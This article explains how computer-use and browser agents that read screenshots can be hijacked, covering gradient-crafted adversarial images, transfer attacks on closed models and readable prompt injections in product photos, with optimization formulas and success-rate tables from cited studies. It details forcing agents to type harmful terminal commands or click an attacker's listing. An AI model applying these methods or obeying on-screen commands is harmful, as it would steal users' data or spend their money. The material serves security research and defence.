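# Crafted Pixels and Readable Commands: Two Ways to Hijack Agents That See the Screen

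## How an agent that reads screenshots can be misled

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The program then carries out whatever click, keystroke or command the model writes back. A browser agent does the same inside a web browser, and often reads the page's HTML as well.

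Much of what appears on a screen comes from strangers, including product photos, adverts, emails and posts. Anyone who can put content in front of the agent can try to steer it, mainly in two ways. A crafted image is one whose pixels an attacker has optimized, usually with a model's gradients, so that the model responds as the attacker wants. It may look like an ordinary photo to a person. A readable injection is plain text that an attacker places where the agent will see it, to try to redirect the agent.

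Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest television on a shop page, where a seller the user has never heard of controls one of a dozen product pictures and nothing else. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar situation by giving agents the request "help me buy glasses at the cheapest price" on an imitation Amazon page that carried an attacker's instructions.

### One step of the loop

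The agent first captures the screen and often shrinks the capture. The sample code in Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, shrinks a 1512 by 982 pixel screen to 1330 by 864, a factor of about 0.88, to fit a size limit. Anthropic allows 2,576 pixels on the long edge for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 for older ones, so the same screenshot may be shrunk for one model but not for another. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends full-resolution screenshots for more accurate clicks. Using full resolution also removes one step that could blur a crafted image.

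Next the model's software cuts the image into small squares, or patches. Anthropic counts each patch of 28 by 28 pixels as one unit of visual input. The shrunken screen is 48 patches wide and 31 high, for a total of 1,488. If the seller's picture covers 300 by 300 pixels of that screen, it fills about 115 patches, or roughly 8% of the total.

In a typical vision-language model, a network called the vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. The language model reads these vectors together with text. According to *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), that text usually includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a record of earlier steps and, in some agents, a written list of the buttons and pictures that a separate program has found on the screen. The model answers in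 text that typically contains some reasoning, a plan and the next action.

The model's text does nothing until software called the action parser recognizes an action in it. With Anthropic's tool, the model names an action, such as a left click, and gives coordinates in the shrunken screenshot. The developer's program scales them back up, so a click at (665, 432) lands at about (756, 491) on the real screen. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write short scripts that can combine several actions. Either way, the program carries out the actions, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process until the model outputs no more actions.

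Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write one turn of this loop as three functions:

- *y* = *M*(*I*, *b*, *h*): the model *M* reads the screenshot *I*, the user's task *b* and the history *h*, and writes the text *y*.
- *a* = *P*(*y*): the parser *P* turns the text into an action *a*.
- *E′* = *T*(*E*, *a*): the action changes the state of the computer from *E* to *E′*.

The seller can change only a corner of *I*. Any later effect of the attack has to pass through the model's text and the parser.

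### Where each attack enters

Both attacks arrive in the screenshot and do their damage at different points inside *M*.

In the crafted-image attack, the seller uploads a normal-looking photo of a television with slightly altered pixels. The alterations have to survive the browser's rendering and any resizing, so Aichberger and colleagues included an approximation of the resizing step in their optimization. If the alterations survive, the encoder turns the photo into vectors that no longer describe a television. The language model then processes this false input normally and may output a click on the seller's "buy" button.

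When an attacker optimizes through the whole model, as Liu and colleagues did, the altered vectors only have to make one chosen piece of text the model's most likely output. They don't have to describe a different object. "The encoder is fooled" is therefore a fair but slightly loose summary, because the attack also exploits how the language model reacts to vectors that ordinary photos would never produce.

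In a readable injection, the encoder makes no mistake. The seller's picture contains a printed line telling the agent to open a different page and enter the user's details there, and the model reads the line correctly. The agent needs to read text in pictures to compare prices. The model's error is to treat words on the page as though the user had typed them. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that a model may take any text it perceives as a meaningful command, without checking where the text came from or why it is there.

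OpenAI tells developers that text in a page "cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions". But the model itself has to apply this rule each time, to input that mixes the user's words with everyone else's. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist instructions in webpages or images that conflict with the user's, and it runs classifiers over the screenshots, but it warns that Claude still sometimes follows such instructions.

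A defense against one attack may therefore not stop the other. A crafted image could still mislead a model that never followed instructions it found on a page, because the image doesn't rely on words. An encoder immune to pixel manipulation would still accurately pass the seller's printed command to the model.

A crafted image can reach an agent only through its pixels, but if a browser agent also reads HTML, a readable injection can reach it through the page's code as well. Cao and colleagues put their attack text both on the rendered screen and in the code, so that an agent could pick it up from either.

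Both attacks may get only one step, because a misled click changes the screen and the seller's picture may be gone from the next screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues got around this by making the target text a whole program, so one bad reply was enough. Current tools make long replies routine. Anthropic's lets the model return several actions at once. Because one reply can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve risky steps to check before each action.

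### Where the two attacks came from

Crafted images grew out of early attacks on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category, where the only harm was a wrong label. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could cause such errors, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the best-known case, an altered photo of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with high confidence.

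Text attacks are more recent. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on an apple could make CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, classify the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. The label contained no command, but it outweighed the fruit in CLIP's classification. Once models learned to follow instructions, written text could also give them commands. In 2026, Ling and colleagues put printed commands in view of a camera on a small ground vehicle, and they report success rates above 80%, even with changes in distance, lighting and text rotation.

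### What the attacker knows and may change

How hard the attack is depends first on what the seller knows about the agent. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a chosen output more likely. If the user's agent runs on an open model, the seller can download the weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as is usual with closed commercial models. In some studies, the attacker has even less access or information. Ling and colleagues' attacker cannot query the target system at all, and Cao and colleagues' attacker knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works.

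A readable injection can work under those conditions because the attacker needs no gradients to write a sentence. Crafting an image does require gradients, so attackers commonly build it on a surrogate, an open model, before trying it on the real target. The attack transfers if the image also works on a model the attacker could not inspect. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) built images on CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and sent them to five other systems, among them MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. They treated the five as closed, but all were open models, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence of how the attack would do against a commercial agent.

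The attacker also faces a limit on how far the picture may change. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any single pixel value may move:

‖*x*(clean) − *x*(altered)‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change anywhere in the image. Screens store each colour of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8 a value of 200 can end up anywhere between 192 and 208. Liu and colleagues allowed about 32, an eighth of the range, which a careful viewer might well notice. An attack on an agent must also keep its changes inside the region the attacker controls, which in the example is the seller's photo but not the prices around it.

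Readable injections have no such budget, but a person could read them too. That matters only if someone is watching, and Cao and colleagues assume that the user has handed over the task and left the agent unsupervised.

### Three meanings of success

Studies summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate means little unless the reader knows which of three broad definitions of success the study used.

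1. The answer changed. The agent names the wrong television as the cheapest, or describes the seller's photo as something else. Zhao and colleagues' attack reached this level in 2023, when the captioning model BLIP-2 described a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair as a drawing of a sports car.
2. The model produced the exact target output. It wrote, word for word, the line the seller chose, such as an instruction to open a particular page.
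3. The agent executed the harmful action. The parser accepted the line, the program ran it, and the computer ended up in the state the seller wanted, with an order placed or a file gone. This is end-to-end success.

Liu and colleagues measured the drop from the second level to the third. They placed crafted image patches on web pages they controlled and ran agents built on five open models through ordinary desktop tasks. The patches were designed to make the agent type a command into a terminal, a text window for running commands. These commands copied private keys, altered settings or stopped services. The researchers tested each model on 120 cases, using patches optimized on that same model.

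| Model behind the agent | Exact target text | Parsed as the target action | Harm carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The same experiment could be reported with a headline figure of either 84.5% or 20.3%. The average also obscures large differences between models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 cases in which the agent did the damage, and UI-TARS for none.

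Some features of the setup make the attack look more effective than it otherwise would. The attacker had the target model's weights and knew exactly where on the page the patch would be. When Liu and colleagues moved a patch away from its trained position, the target text appeared in 0 of 96 trials, compared with 11 of 12 at the original position. The harmless tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, which was one of the steps in the attack.

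Part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% also comes from displaying the patch in a browser. Liu and colleagues measured the first figure offline, on stored screenshots, and the other two on live pages, where rendering, cropping and compression disturb the patch. The parser may therefore have rejected fewer successful hits than the table suggests.

A low end-to-end rate can also mean that the agent is clumsy. UI-TARS wrote the target text every time and then mis-clicked or repeated itself. Cao and colleagues, who tested readable injections, also found a UI-TARS model susceptible to the attack but not capable enough to finish the malicious task. A more capable agent will probably also be better at carrying out the seller's instructions once it has accepted them, so the zero in the table offers little reassurance.

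For readable injections, Cao and colleagues similarly distinguish between attempting the attacker's task and completing it, with three language models voting on each of 306 cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, attempted the malicious task in 47.8% of cases and completed it in 31.7% when running as a full computer-use agent on the imitation Amazon pages. Comparing that 31.7% with Liu and colleagues' 84.5% doesn't show that crafted images are the stronger attack, because the first figure counts finished tasks on a closed model whose weights the attacker never had, while the second counts lines of text from open models that the attacker could inspect in full.

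## How a crafted image takes control of a known model

Suppose the agent in the television example runs on an open model and the seller has downloaded its weights. The seller can then calculate how any change to the photo would alter the agent's reply, and search for a change that produces the reply the seller wants. The seller can test the photo on a private copy of the agent before uploading it, so the search needs no trial and error on the live shop.

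### The optimization problem

Let *I* be the screenshot, *t* the text that the model *M* reads with it, and *y*\* the output the seller is after. The seller looks for a change δ (delta) to the pixels that solves this problem:

minimize over δ: *L*( *M*(*I* + δ, *t*), *y*\* )

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and δ = 0 outside the seller's photo

*L* is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model gets closer to writing *y*\*. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*\*. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this loss is a sum over the tokens of the target:

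*L* = −Σ log *P*(token *j* of *y*\* | screenshot, text, earlier tokens of *y*\*)

Aichberger and colleagues stopped the search for their Malicious Image Patches once every target token had a probability above 99%. One target was 33 tokens long. A model that samples from its own probabilities would write all of it at least about 72% of the time (0.99 to the power of 33), and a model that always picks the most likely token would write it every time.

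Ordinary training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the photo changes.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent:

1. Set δ to zero, paste the photo into a screenshot, run the model and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient *g*. It holds one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
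3. Move every pixel value a small step against its gradient: δ ← δ − α*g*, where α sets the step size.
4. Project δ back into the permitted range. With ε = 8, a change that has grown to +11 returns to +8. Changes outside the seller's photo return to zero, fractions become whole numbers, and every pixel stays between 0 and 255.
5. Compute a new gradient and repeat until the loss is low enough.

The steps have to be small because a gradient describes the model accurately only near the current image. Aichberger and colleagues needed up to 600 steps for a patch in a desktop background and up to 3,000 for a picture in a social media post.

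Step 2 works only if every operation between the uploaded file and the loss has a usable derivative, and in a real agent several don't. An easily overlooked one is the conversion by the monitor's colour profile, which changes a page's pixel values before they reach the screenshot. For *EnvInjection*, an attack they later renamed WebInject, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to imitate this conversion for each type of monitor and computed gradients through the network. The attack failed entirely when they ignored the conversion.

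Aichberger and colleagues faced a similar obstacle in the program that draws numbered boxes around buttons before the model sees the screen. They ran that program once, kept its output fixed, and placed the patch where no box would overlap it.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows why a budget of 8 out of 255 can be enough. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a screenshot has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in three colours, which gives 3 million values, each scaled from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more likely the agent is to click the seller's button. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.0001.

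On this scale ε = 8/255 is about 0.031. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 0.031 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Ignoring pixels that are already fully dark or bright, every change pushes the score up:

change in score = ε × Σ|*w*| = 0.0314 × 3,000,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 9.4

If the score feeds a standard yes-or-no output, a rise of 9.4 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 12,000, although few people would notice the change to any one pixel. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.005, because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel out. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation of adversarial examples in 2014.

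The seller controls far less than the whole screen. A photo of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so the same calculation gives a rise of only about 0.85, which roughly doubles the odds. Real models are not linear, and a search through a deep network can find much stronger effects than this calculation suggests. But other things being equal, an attacker can do less with a small picture than with a large one.

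### Making the image survive a changing page

An image that an attacker has tuned on one screenshot can fail when the screen changes slightly. Aichberger and colleagues optimized each patch for a single request and a single screenshot, and it worked every time on that combination. It still worked in 31% to 100% of attempts with new requests on the same screenshot, depending on the setting. It never worked on new screenshots, although these differed only in the positions of the desktop icons or the other posts in the feed.

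The remedy is to minimize the average loss over many situations instead of the loss in one:

minimize over δ: average over screens *s* and texts *t* of *L*( *M*(*s* + δ, *t*), *y*\* )

Nobody can compute this average over every possible page, so each step uses a small random sample. Aichberger and colleagues combined 12 requests with 12 screenshots and drew eight pairs per step. The search now took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. On requests and screenshots that the search had not used, the patches worked every time when the model always took its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled at full randomness. They were less reliable on an agent with a different box-drawing program, where they worked 40% to 98% of the time without random sampling.

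Aichberger and colleagues always placed the attacker's post first in the feed and the desktop patch in the centre of the background. Position matters a great deal. In *AgentHijack*, moved patches had 0 hits in 96 trials. One likely reason is that the model's software cuts the screenshot into a grid. If the photo shifts by ten pixels, each square holds a different slice of it, and the vectors change.

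A seller can't choose where a product appears on a shop's page, so the attack has to average over positions too. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built an imitation clothing shop with five products on the page, and averaged the gradient over all five positions the attacker's product could take. They also varied the competing products, holding them fixed for a block of steps before replacing one.

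The slow replacement seems to matter. Chameleon, an attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, draws a new position and new neighbours at every step. In Seip and Hein's tests, it led the agent to choose the attacker's product 31.1% of the time, compared with 20.7% for an unaltered photo. They attribute the weak result to gradients that did not point in a consistent direction from one step to the next.

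The agent's earlier steps also affect the result. Seip and Hein normally optimized with the full record of how the agent had reached the shop. When they left it out, success on a subset of 12 products fell by 13 to 26 percentage points.

### Forcing an exact command

In the most direct version of the attack, *y*\* is a fixed piece of text that the agent's software will execute. Aichberger and colleagues targeted two programs, one that fills the computer's memory until it overflows and another, 52 tokens long, that opens a pornographic website. They used complete programs because, in their experience, an agent that was only steered toward the goal often failed to put the harmful program together itself.

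Their success rates count replies that match the target exactly, the second of the three levels of success. They also tested whether a patch still worked when the agent met it partway through a task. The agent first took up to ten steps to open a browser and find the social media site, so the model's input included a record of those steps when it reached the patch. On new screenshots, without random sampling, the memory program appeared in 67% of attempts and the website program in 42%.

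WebInject instead aims at a single action, such as a click at chosen coordinates, which could earn an attacker money from fake advert clicks or start a malware download. Wang and colleagues averaged over likely user requests, several types of monitor and invented histories of earlier actions. They also changed only the part of the page that all those monitors would show. On agents running Google's open model Gemma 3, WebInject's success rate was 91 percentage points higher than the best rival attack's.

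An attack with a fixed target can still fail after the model writes the target text, because gradient descent doesn't pass through the software that reads the reply. Liu and colleagues could optimize only for the command text, and had to rely on the parser to recognize it and the computer to carry it out. *AgentHijack* tested 600 cases, combining 15 harmful goals, two web pages, four harmless user tasks and five models. The model wrote the complete target text in 84.5% of cases (T-ASR). The parser recognized the target action, which required opening a terminal and then entering the command, in 47.0% (TAPR). Only 20.3% ended in damage to the computer (E2E-ASR).

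The models failed in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrapped the command in explanations or broke it into fragments that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes wrote the command in the offline test but went back to the user's task in live runs. Even a command that the parser accepted could end up in the wrong window or arrive in the wrong order.

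In at least one successful run, the agent copied the target file and then returned to the software installation the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked might not notice anything wrong.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the optimized patch with harmless crops of ordinary web pages, and the attack did not occur. The effect therefore came from the optimized pixels, not from adding an extra picture.

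### Changing which item the agent picks

The television seller wants the agent to click on one particular listing, so a fixed command is a poor target for the crafted image. Many agents number the items on a page and reply with something like "click item 3". If the shop reorders its results so that item 3 is a rival's television, an image that reliably produces "click item 3" makes the agent click on the rival's listing.

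Han, Li and colleagues (2026) designed WebMirage, the attack in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, around this problem. They identified the places on a page that hold the same kind of item, such as the cells of a product grid. At each step of the search, they put the attacker's picture in one of these places, filled the others with ordinary listings, and rebuilt the numbered list as the agent would see it. The target became whichever number the attacker's item had on that version of the page.

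An agent's reply may contain a paragraph of reasoning, but the parser typically keeps only an action and an item label. Han and colleagues traced the agents' code to find which parts of the reply reach the browser, and optimized only those tokens. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5.

Replacing the full reply with the short target raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%. The search took 441 rounds on average, whereas with the full reply it never finished within its limit of 1,500 rounds. Attackers who know the parser can thus avoid some of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured, at least when the goal is a single click rather than a command typed into a terminal.

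The 91.9% success rate comes from 2,250 tasks on a test shop and 13 live public websites. Han and colleagues swapped one picture inside their own browser without changing the sites. They used four agent configurations and six open models, and counted a success only when the browser executed the click on the attacker's item. The strongest competing attack, Chameleon, reached 17.4%.

Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the undisturbed agent finished the job and chose an item other than the attacker's target, so every success is a real change of choice. But they had to adapt the rival attacks to their own setting, and gave Chameleon a fixed item number as its target. That adaptation may explain part of Chameleon's low score, although Seip and Hein also found the attack weak. The comparison covers only six fairly small models, most of them from 2023 or 2024.

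The headline figure also comes from page arrangements used in the search. On new arrangements, success fell by about 2 to 5 points for retail, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5 to 8 points for home services. A harder test on 420 retail tasks varied both the neighbouring products and the position of the attacker's picture, and the attack succeeded 80.0% of the time at the largest shift.

The agent SeeAct clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and went on to complete the purchase, booking or provider selection in 86.9%. Most of the remaining failures came from page-loading errors, pop-ups and login requirements.

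Seip and Hein's attack, PRAC, avoids fixed output altogether. As a model writes each token, it distributes attention over the earlier input, including the patches of the screenshot. These attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the next step of the calculation. PRAC increases the share that goes to the seller's photo:

maximize over δ: average of log( *A*(photo) / *A*(whole screenshot) )

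*A* is the attention that the model's output gives to an area of the screen. If the photo's share of attention rises from 20% to 80%, the logarithm of that share rises from −1.61 to −0.22. The average covers the reply tokens that draw most on the image and the parts of the network whose attention to the screenshot exceeds a minimum. Seip and Hein expected that a model attending mostly to one product would usually choose it.

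Seip and Hein tested four open models, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The agents chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, against 20.7% when the photo was unaltered. A cross-entropy attack, to which they had added the same improvements for position and neighbours, reached 61.1%. When they printed the words "Choose this product" on the photo, the rate was 35.5%, though one untuned phrase is a weak test of what readable text can do.

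An attack succeeded in these tests if the agent named the attacker's product or clicked on it. Seip and Hein excluded runs in which the agent chose nothing or the software couldn't read its reply. These were usually under 2% of runs, but more for EvoCUA and in one setting for Kimi-VL. Liu and colleagues counted such runs as failures, so PRAC's success rate would be somewhat lower under their rules.

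The attack was less consistent on an imitation accommodation site with eight listings, where each picture was smaller and the agent could also compare prices and ratings. The average rate at which agents chose the attacker's listing fell to 50.5%, compared with 11.2% for clean pictures. The rate was still 89.4% for Qwen3-VL but only 25.5% for GLM-4.6V.

An attacker doesn't always need the exact weights of the deployed agent, because companies often build agents by further training an open model. Seip and Hein optimized images on an original model and tested them on four versions adapted this way. On three of them, the success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original. On the fourth, it fell from 94.4% to 57.8% in one setting and from 80.8% to 35.0% in another. On two closed commercial models, the images did little better than clean photos.

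### Attacking one component

An attacker can also optimize the image against only part of the system. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, computed gradients through the vision encoder alone. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested, so the search takes much less computation. The loss is the distance between the encoder's vectors for the altered image and its vectors for a reference image. The attacker either increases the distance from the original image or decreases the distance to a different one.

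Pushing the models away from the original picture was easy: with ε = 0.05, or about 13 out of 255, at least 93% of the altered pictures got descriptions that no longer matched the original. Pulling them towards a chosen picture was much harder, with success rates at the same ε ranging from 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% for Granite-Vision across 1,000 random pairs of pictures. Even at ε = 0.2, or 51 out of 255, no model passed 46%, and a change that large would be hard to miss.

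A small language model judged whether the descriptions matched, and the pictures filled the models' whole visual input, unlike a thumbnail on a page. Keeping the agent from recognizing a television has limited value for its seller, because the agent then has little reason to buy it. The same attack on a rival's photo could be more useful, but the seller can't alter that photo.

Some agents have another weak component, a separate model that captions each picture for the main model. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked such a captioner in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They built VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 tasks on working copies of a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user who may change the pixel values of one picture by at most 16 out of 256. The goal is either to mislead the agent about a fact, such as a price, or to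 make it do something, such as add an item to the basket.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o as the main model, and the attacker did not have its weights. The captioner was open, so Wu and colleagues optimized the image until the captioner wrote the attacker's text as its caption, which GPT-4o then received as readable text. This worked for 92% of captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. With the older GPT-4V as the main model, the agent did so in 67% of tasks.

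Wu and colleagues drew the agent as a graph to find where an attack gets stronger or weaker, a method they call Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE). Each node is a component, and each arrow shows information passing from one component to the next. The number on an arrow is the share of runs in which that information would lead to the attacker's goal if every later component followed it. The arrow from the captioner to GPT-4o is labeled 0.92 and the arrow leaving GPT-4o is labeled 0.31, so GPT-4o stopped about two thirds of the bad captions.

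Adding a component that checks the agent helps only if the attacker's picture can't influence that component. In one design, an evaluator model reviews the finished attempt and can order a second one. The attack rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator read only clean captions, but rose to 36% when it also read the attacker's caption, because it approved more harmful attempts and rejected some harmless ones. A component that scores possible actions before the agent takes one had a similar effect, with an attack rate of 26% when the component was clean and 38% when it was attacked.

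An attack through the captioner can't work on an agent that doesn't have one. SeeAct and WebVoyager, which Han and colleagues ran on public websites, have no captioner, and the tools from Anthropic and OpenAI also send the screenshot straight to the main model.

### How much the attacker has to control

The attacks assume very different amounts of access to the screen.

| Attack | What the attacker can alter | Intended effect |
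|---|---|---|
| WebInject (Wang and colleagues) | The code of a whole web page | One chosen action, such as a click at set coordinates |
| Malicious Image Patches (Aichberger and colleagues) | A desktop background or the picture in one post, about a seventh of the screenshot | A complete harmful program |
| AgentHijack (Liu and colleagues) | A 700 by 500 pixel area at a fixed place on the attacker's own page | A terminal command |
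| VisualWebArena-Adv (Wu and colleagues) | One picture, under 5% of the page's pixels | A false belief or an unwanted action |
| WebMirage (Han and colleagues) | One thumbnail, in any of several similar places | A click on the attacker's item |
| PRAC (Seip and Hein) | One product photo, in an unknown place among five or eight | The choice of the attacker's product |

*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of tools for detecting attacks on web agents, classifies WebInject's attacker as the website's owner and VisualWebArena-Adv's as a malicious user. This difference affects how likely each attack is. A site owner can already move buttons, change prices and redirect links for everyone who visits, so crafted pixels mainly add a way to mislead agents without human visitors noticing anything odd. A seller on someone else's site can't do any of that, so crafted pixels give the seller a new ability.

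But the seller's picture is also small, and its size affects the results. WebMirage's lowest rates, 69% to 80% depending on the model, came from home services sites, which often use small thumbnails in dense layouts. Han and colleagues suggest the requests there may also have contributed, because a user who wants a babysitter with experience gives the agent a reason to read the text as well as look at the photo.

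An attacker can compensate for a small picture by changing its pixels more. On retail tasks, WebMirage's average success rate was 73.2% when pixel values could change by up to 8 out of 255, 93.8% at 16, and 98.9% at 32. However, larger changes are easier for a shopper to notice.

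## Why crafted images transfer imperfectly to closed models

If the user's agent runs on a closed commercial model, the seller has to craft the photo using surrogate models and hope it transfers. Such photos can often make a closed model describe the wrong thing, but there is much less evidence that they can make it write a particular command.

### Building the image on other models

Like Zini and colleagues' attack, the strongest recent transfer attacks work on vision encoders alone, but they use several open encoders at once. The attacker alters the photo until all of them produce vectors similar to those of a target picture, such as a cat on a sofa. If the closed model's encoder also produces similar vectors, the model describes the photo as a cat on a sofa. Researchers often call this feature matching, and Zhao and colleagues used an early form of it in 2023.

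Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe one of the most effective versions, IAU-FOA. ("MLLMs" are multimodal large language models, which here means vision-language models.) The attack works like this:

1. Choose the surrogates. IAU-FOA uses five encoders: three versions of CLIP, the encoder from the small open model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.
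2. Choose a target picture.
3. Compare the two pictures as wholes. Each encoder produces one vector, *X*, that summarizes the attacker's photo and another, *Y*, that summarizes the target. The loss is 1 − cos(*X*, *Y*), which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.
4. Compare the details. The encoder also produces a vector for each patch. The attack sorts these into ten groups per picture and pairs the groups by optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost. A group with no good counterpart counts for less.
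5. Vary the input. M-Attack, a 2025 method on which several later ones build, crops the picture at random during the search, so that the alteration cannot depend on one exact framing. IAU-FOA also makes five copies at different brightness levels, changes the strength of red, green and blue in each, and averages the gradients.
6. Add up the losses from all five encoders, move each pixel value by 1 out of 255 in the direction that lowers the total, and keep the overall change within 16 out of 255. Repeat 300 times.
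7. Submit the finished picture to the closed model.

The search never contacts the closed model and takes little compute. PRAF-Attack, a similar method from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), needs about 109 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. It starts from a coarse version of the target and sharpens it in three stages, so the search sets the overall content before the fine detail.

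A little calculus shows when such an image will transfer. Let *J* measure how closely the closed model's view of the photo matches the target, and let *g* be its gradient, which the attacker cannot see. If the attacker changes the pixels by a small step *d*, then

change in *J* ≈ *g* · *d*

The attacker computes *d* from the surrogates, so the step helps only if it also increases the attacker's objective on the closed model. If each encoder's gradient has one part that all encoders share and another specific to that encoder, averaging over five encoders keeps the shared part. If the specific parts are independent and about equally large, averaging shrinks them to about 45% of their size (1/√5).

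Whether closed models are similar enough to the surrogates for crafted images to transfer has to be tested. Jia and colleagues prove that pairing the patch groups by optimal transport gives a better step on the closed model than matching every group with every other, but only if the closed model's gradient favours the correct pairs. They add that the proof does not show that any particular closed model meets this condition.

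The experiments suggest that the averaging matters. On 100 pairs of pictures and six closed models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour, and to 69.2% without the patch matching. Running the search for 400 or 500 steps instead of 300 did not help. A longer search keeps lowering the loss on the surrogates, but some of that gain may come from quirks of the surrogates that the closed models don't share.

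### Two bodies of results that seem to disagree

In 2024, transfer looked nearly impossible. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers optimized each image to make a model give harmful answers to a whole set of harmful requests, and another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

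Every image worked on the model it was built for, usually within 500 steps, but almost none worked on any other model. Sharing a vision encoder or language model made no difference, and neither did whether the language model had gone through safety training. An image built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases:

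- *Same starting point, more training data.* They built an image on one model and tried it on three others that had started from identical weights but had seen additional data. The score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original.
- *The same model, trained for longer.* An image built after one pass through the training data lost most of its effect after three passes. It scored about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.
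- *Same starting point, different order of training.* Some developers first train only the small network that connects the encoder to the language model, and then train both that network and the language model. Images built on models trained in one stage did not transfer to the two-stage version at all.
- *Eight near-copies.* An image built on eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly to a ninth, unless the ninth was the two-stage version.

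The evidence from two years later looks very different. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues sent IAU-FOA images to five closed models, using 1,000 image pairs for each, and compared the results with those of two earlier feature-matching attacks.

| Closed model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
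| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The test on the five newer models is fairer than Jia and colleagues' main comparison, in which IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on six older closed models. They had chosen several of the attack's settings by trying them on those six models, but not on the newer five. An attacker could also tune settings this way, but it makes the result look a little better than a first attempt would.

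Wang and colleagues tested several of the same earlier attacks on GPT-5.4 for the PRAF-Attack paper and got rates within about two points of those in the IAU-FOA paper. This agreement shows that the measurements are repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the scoring is right because the two teams share an author and a scoring method.

### What the feature-matching papers count

The two sets of results measure different things. In a feature-matching test, the closed model is asked only to describe the altered photo and the target picture, each in a caption of at most 25 words in the IAU-FOA tests and 20 in the PRAF-Attack tests. GPT-4o then rates how similar the two captions are, from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating is at least 0.5.

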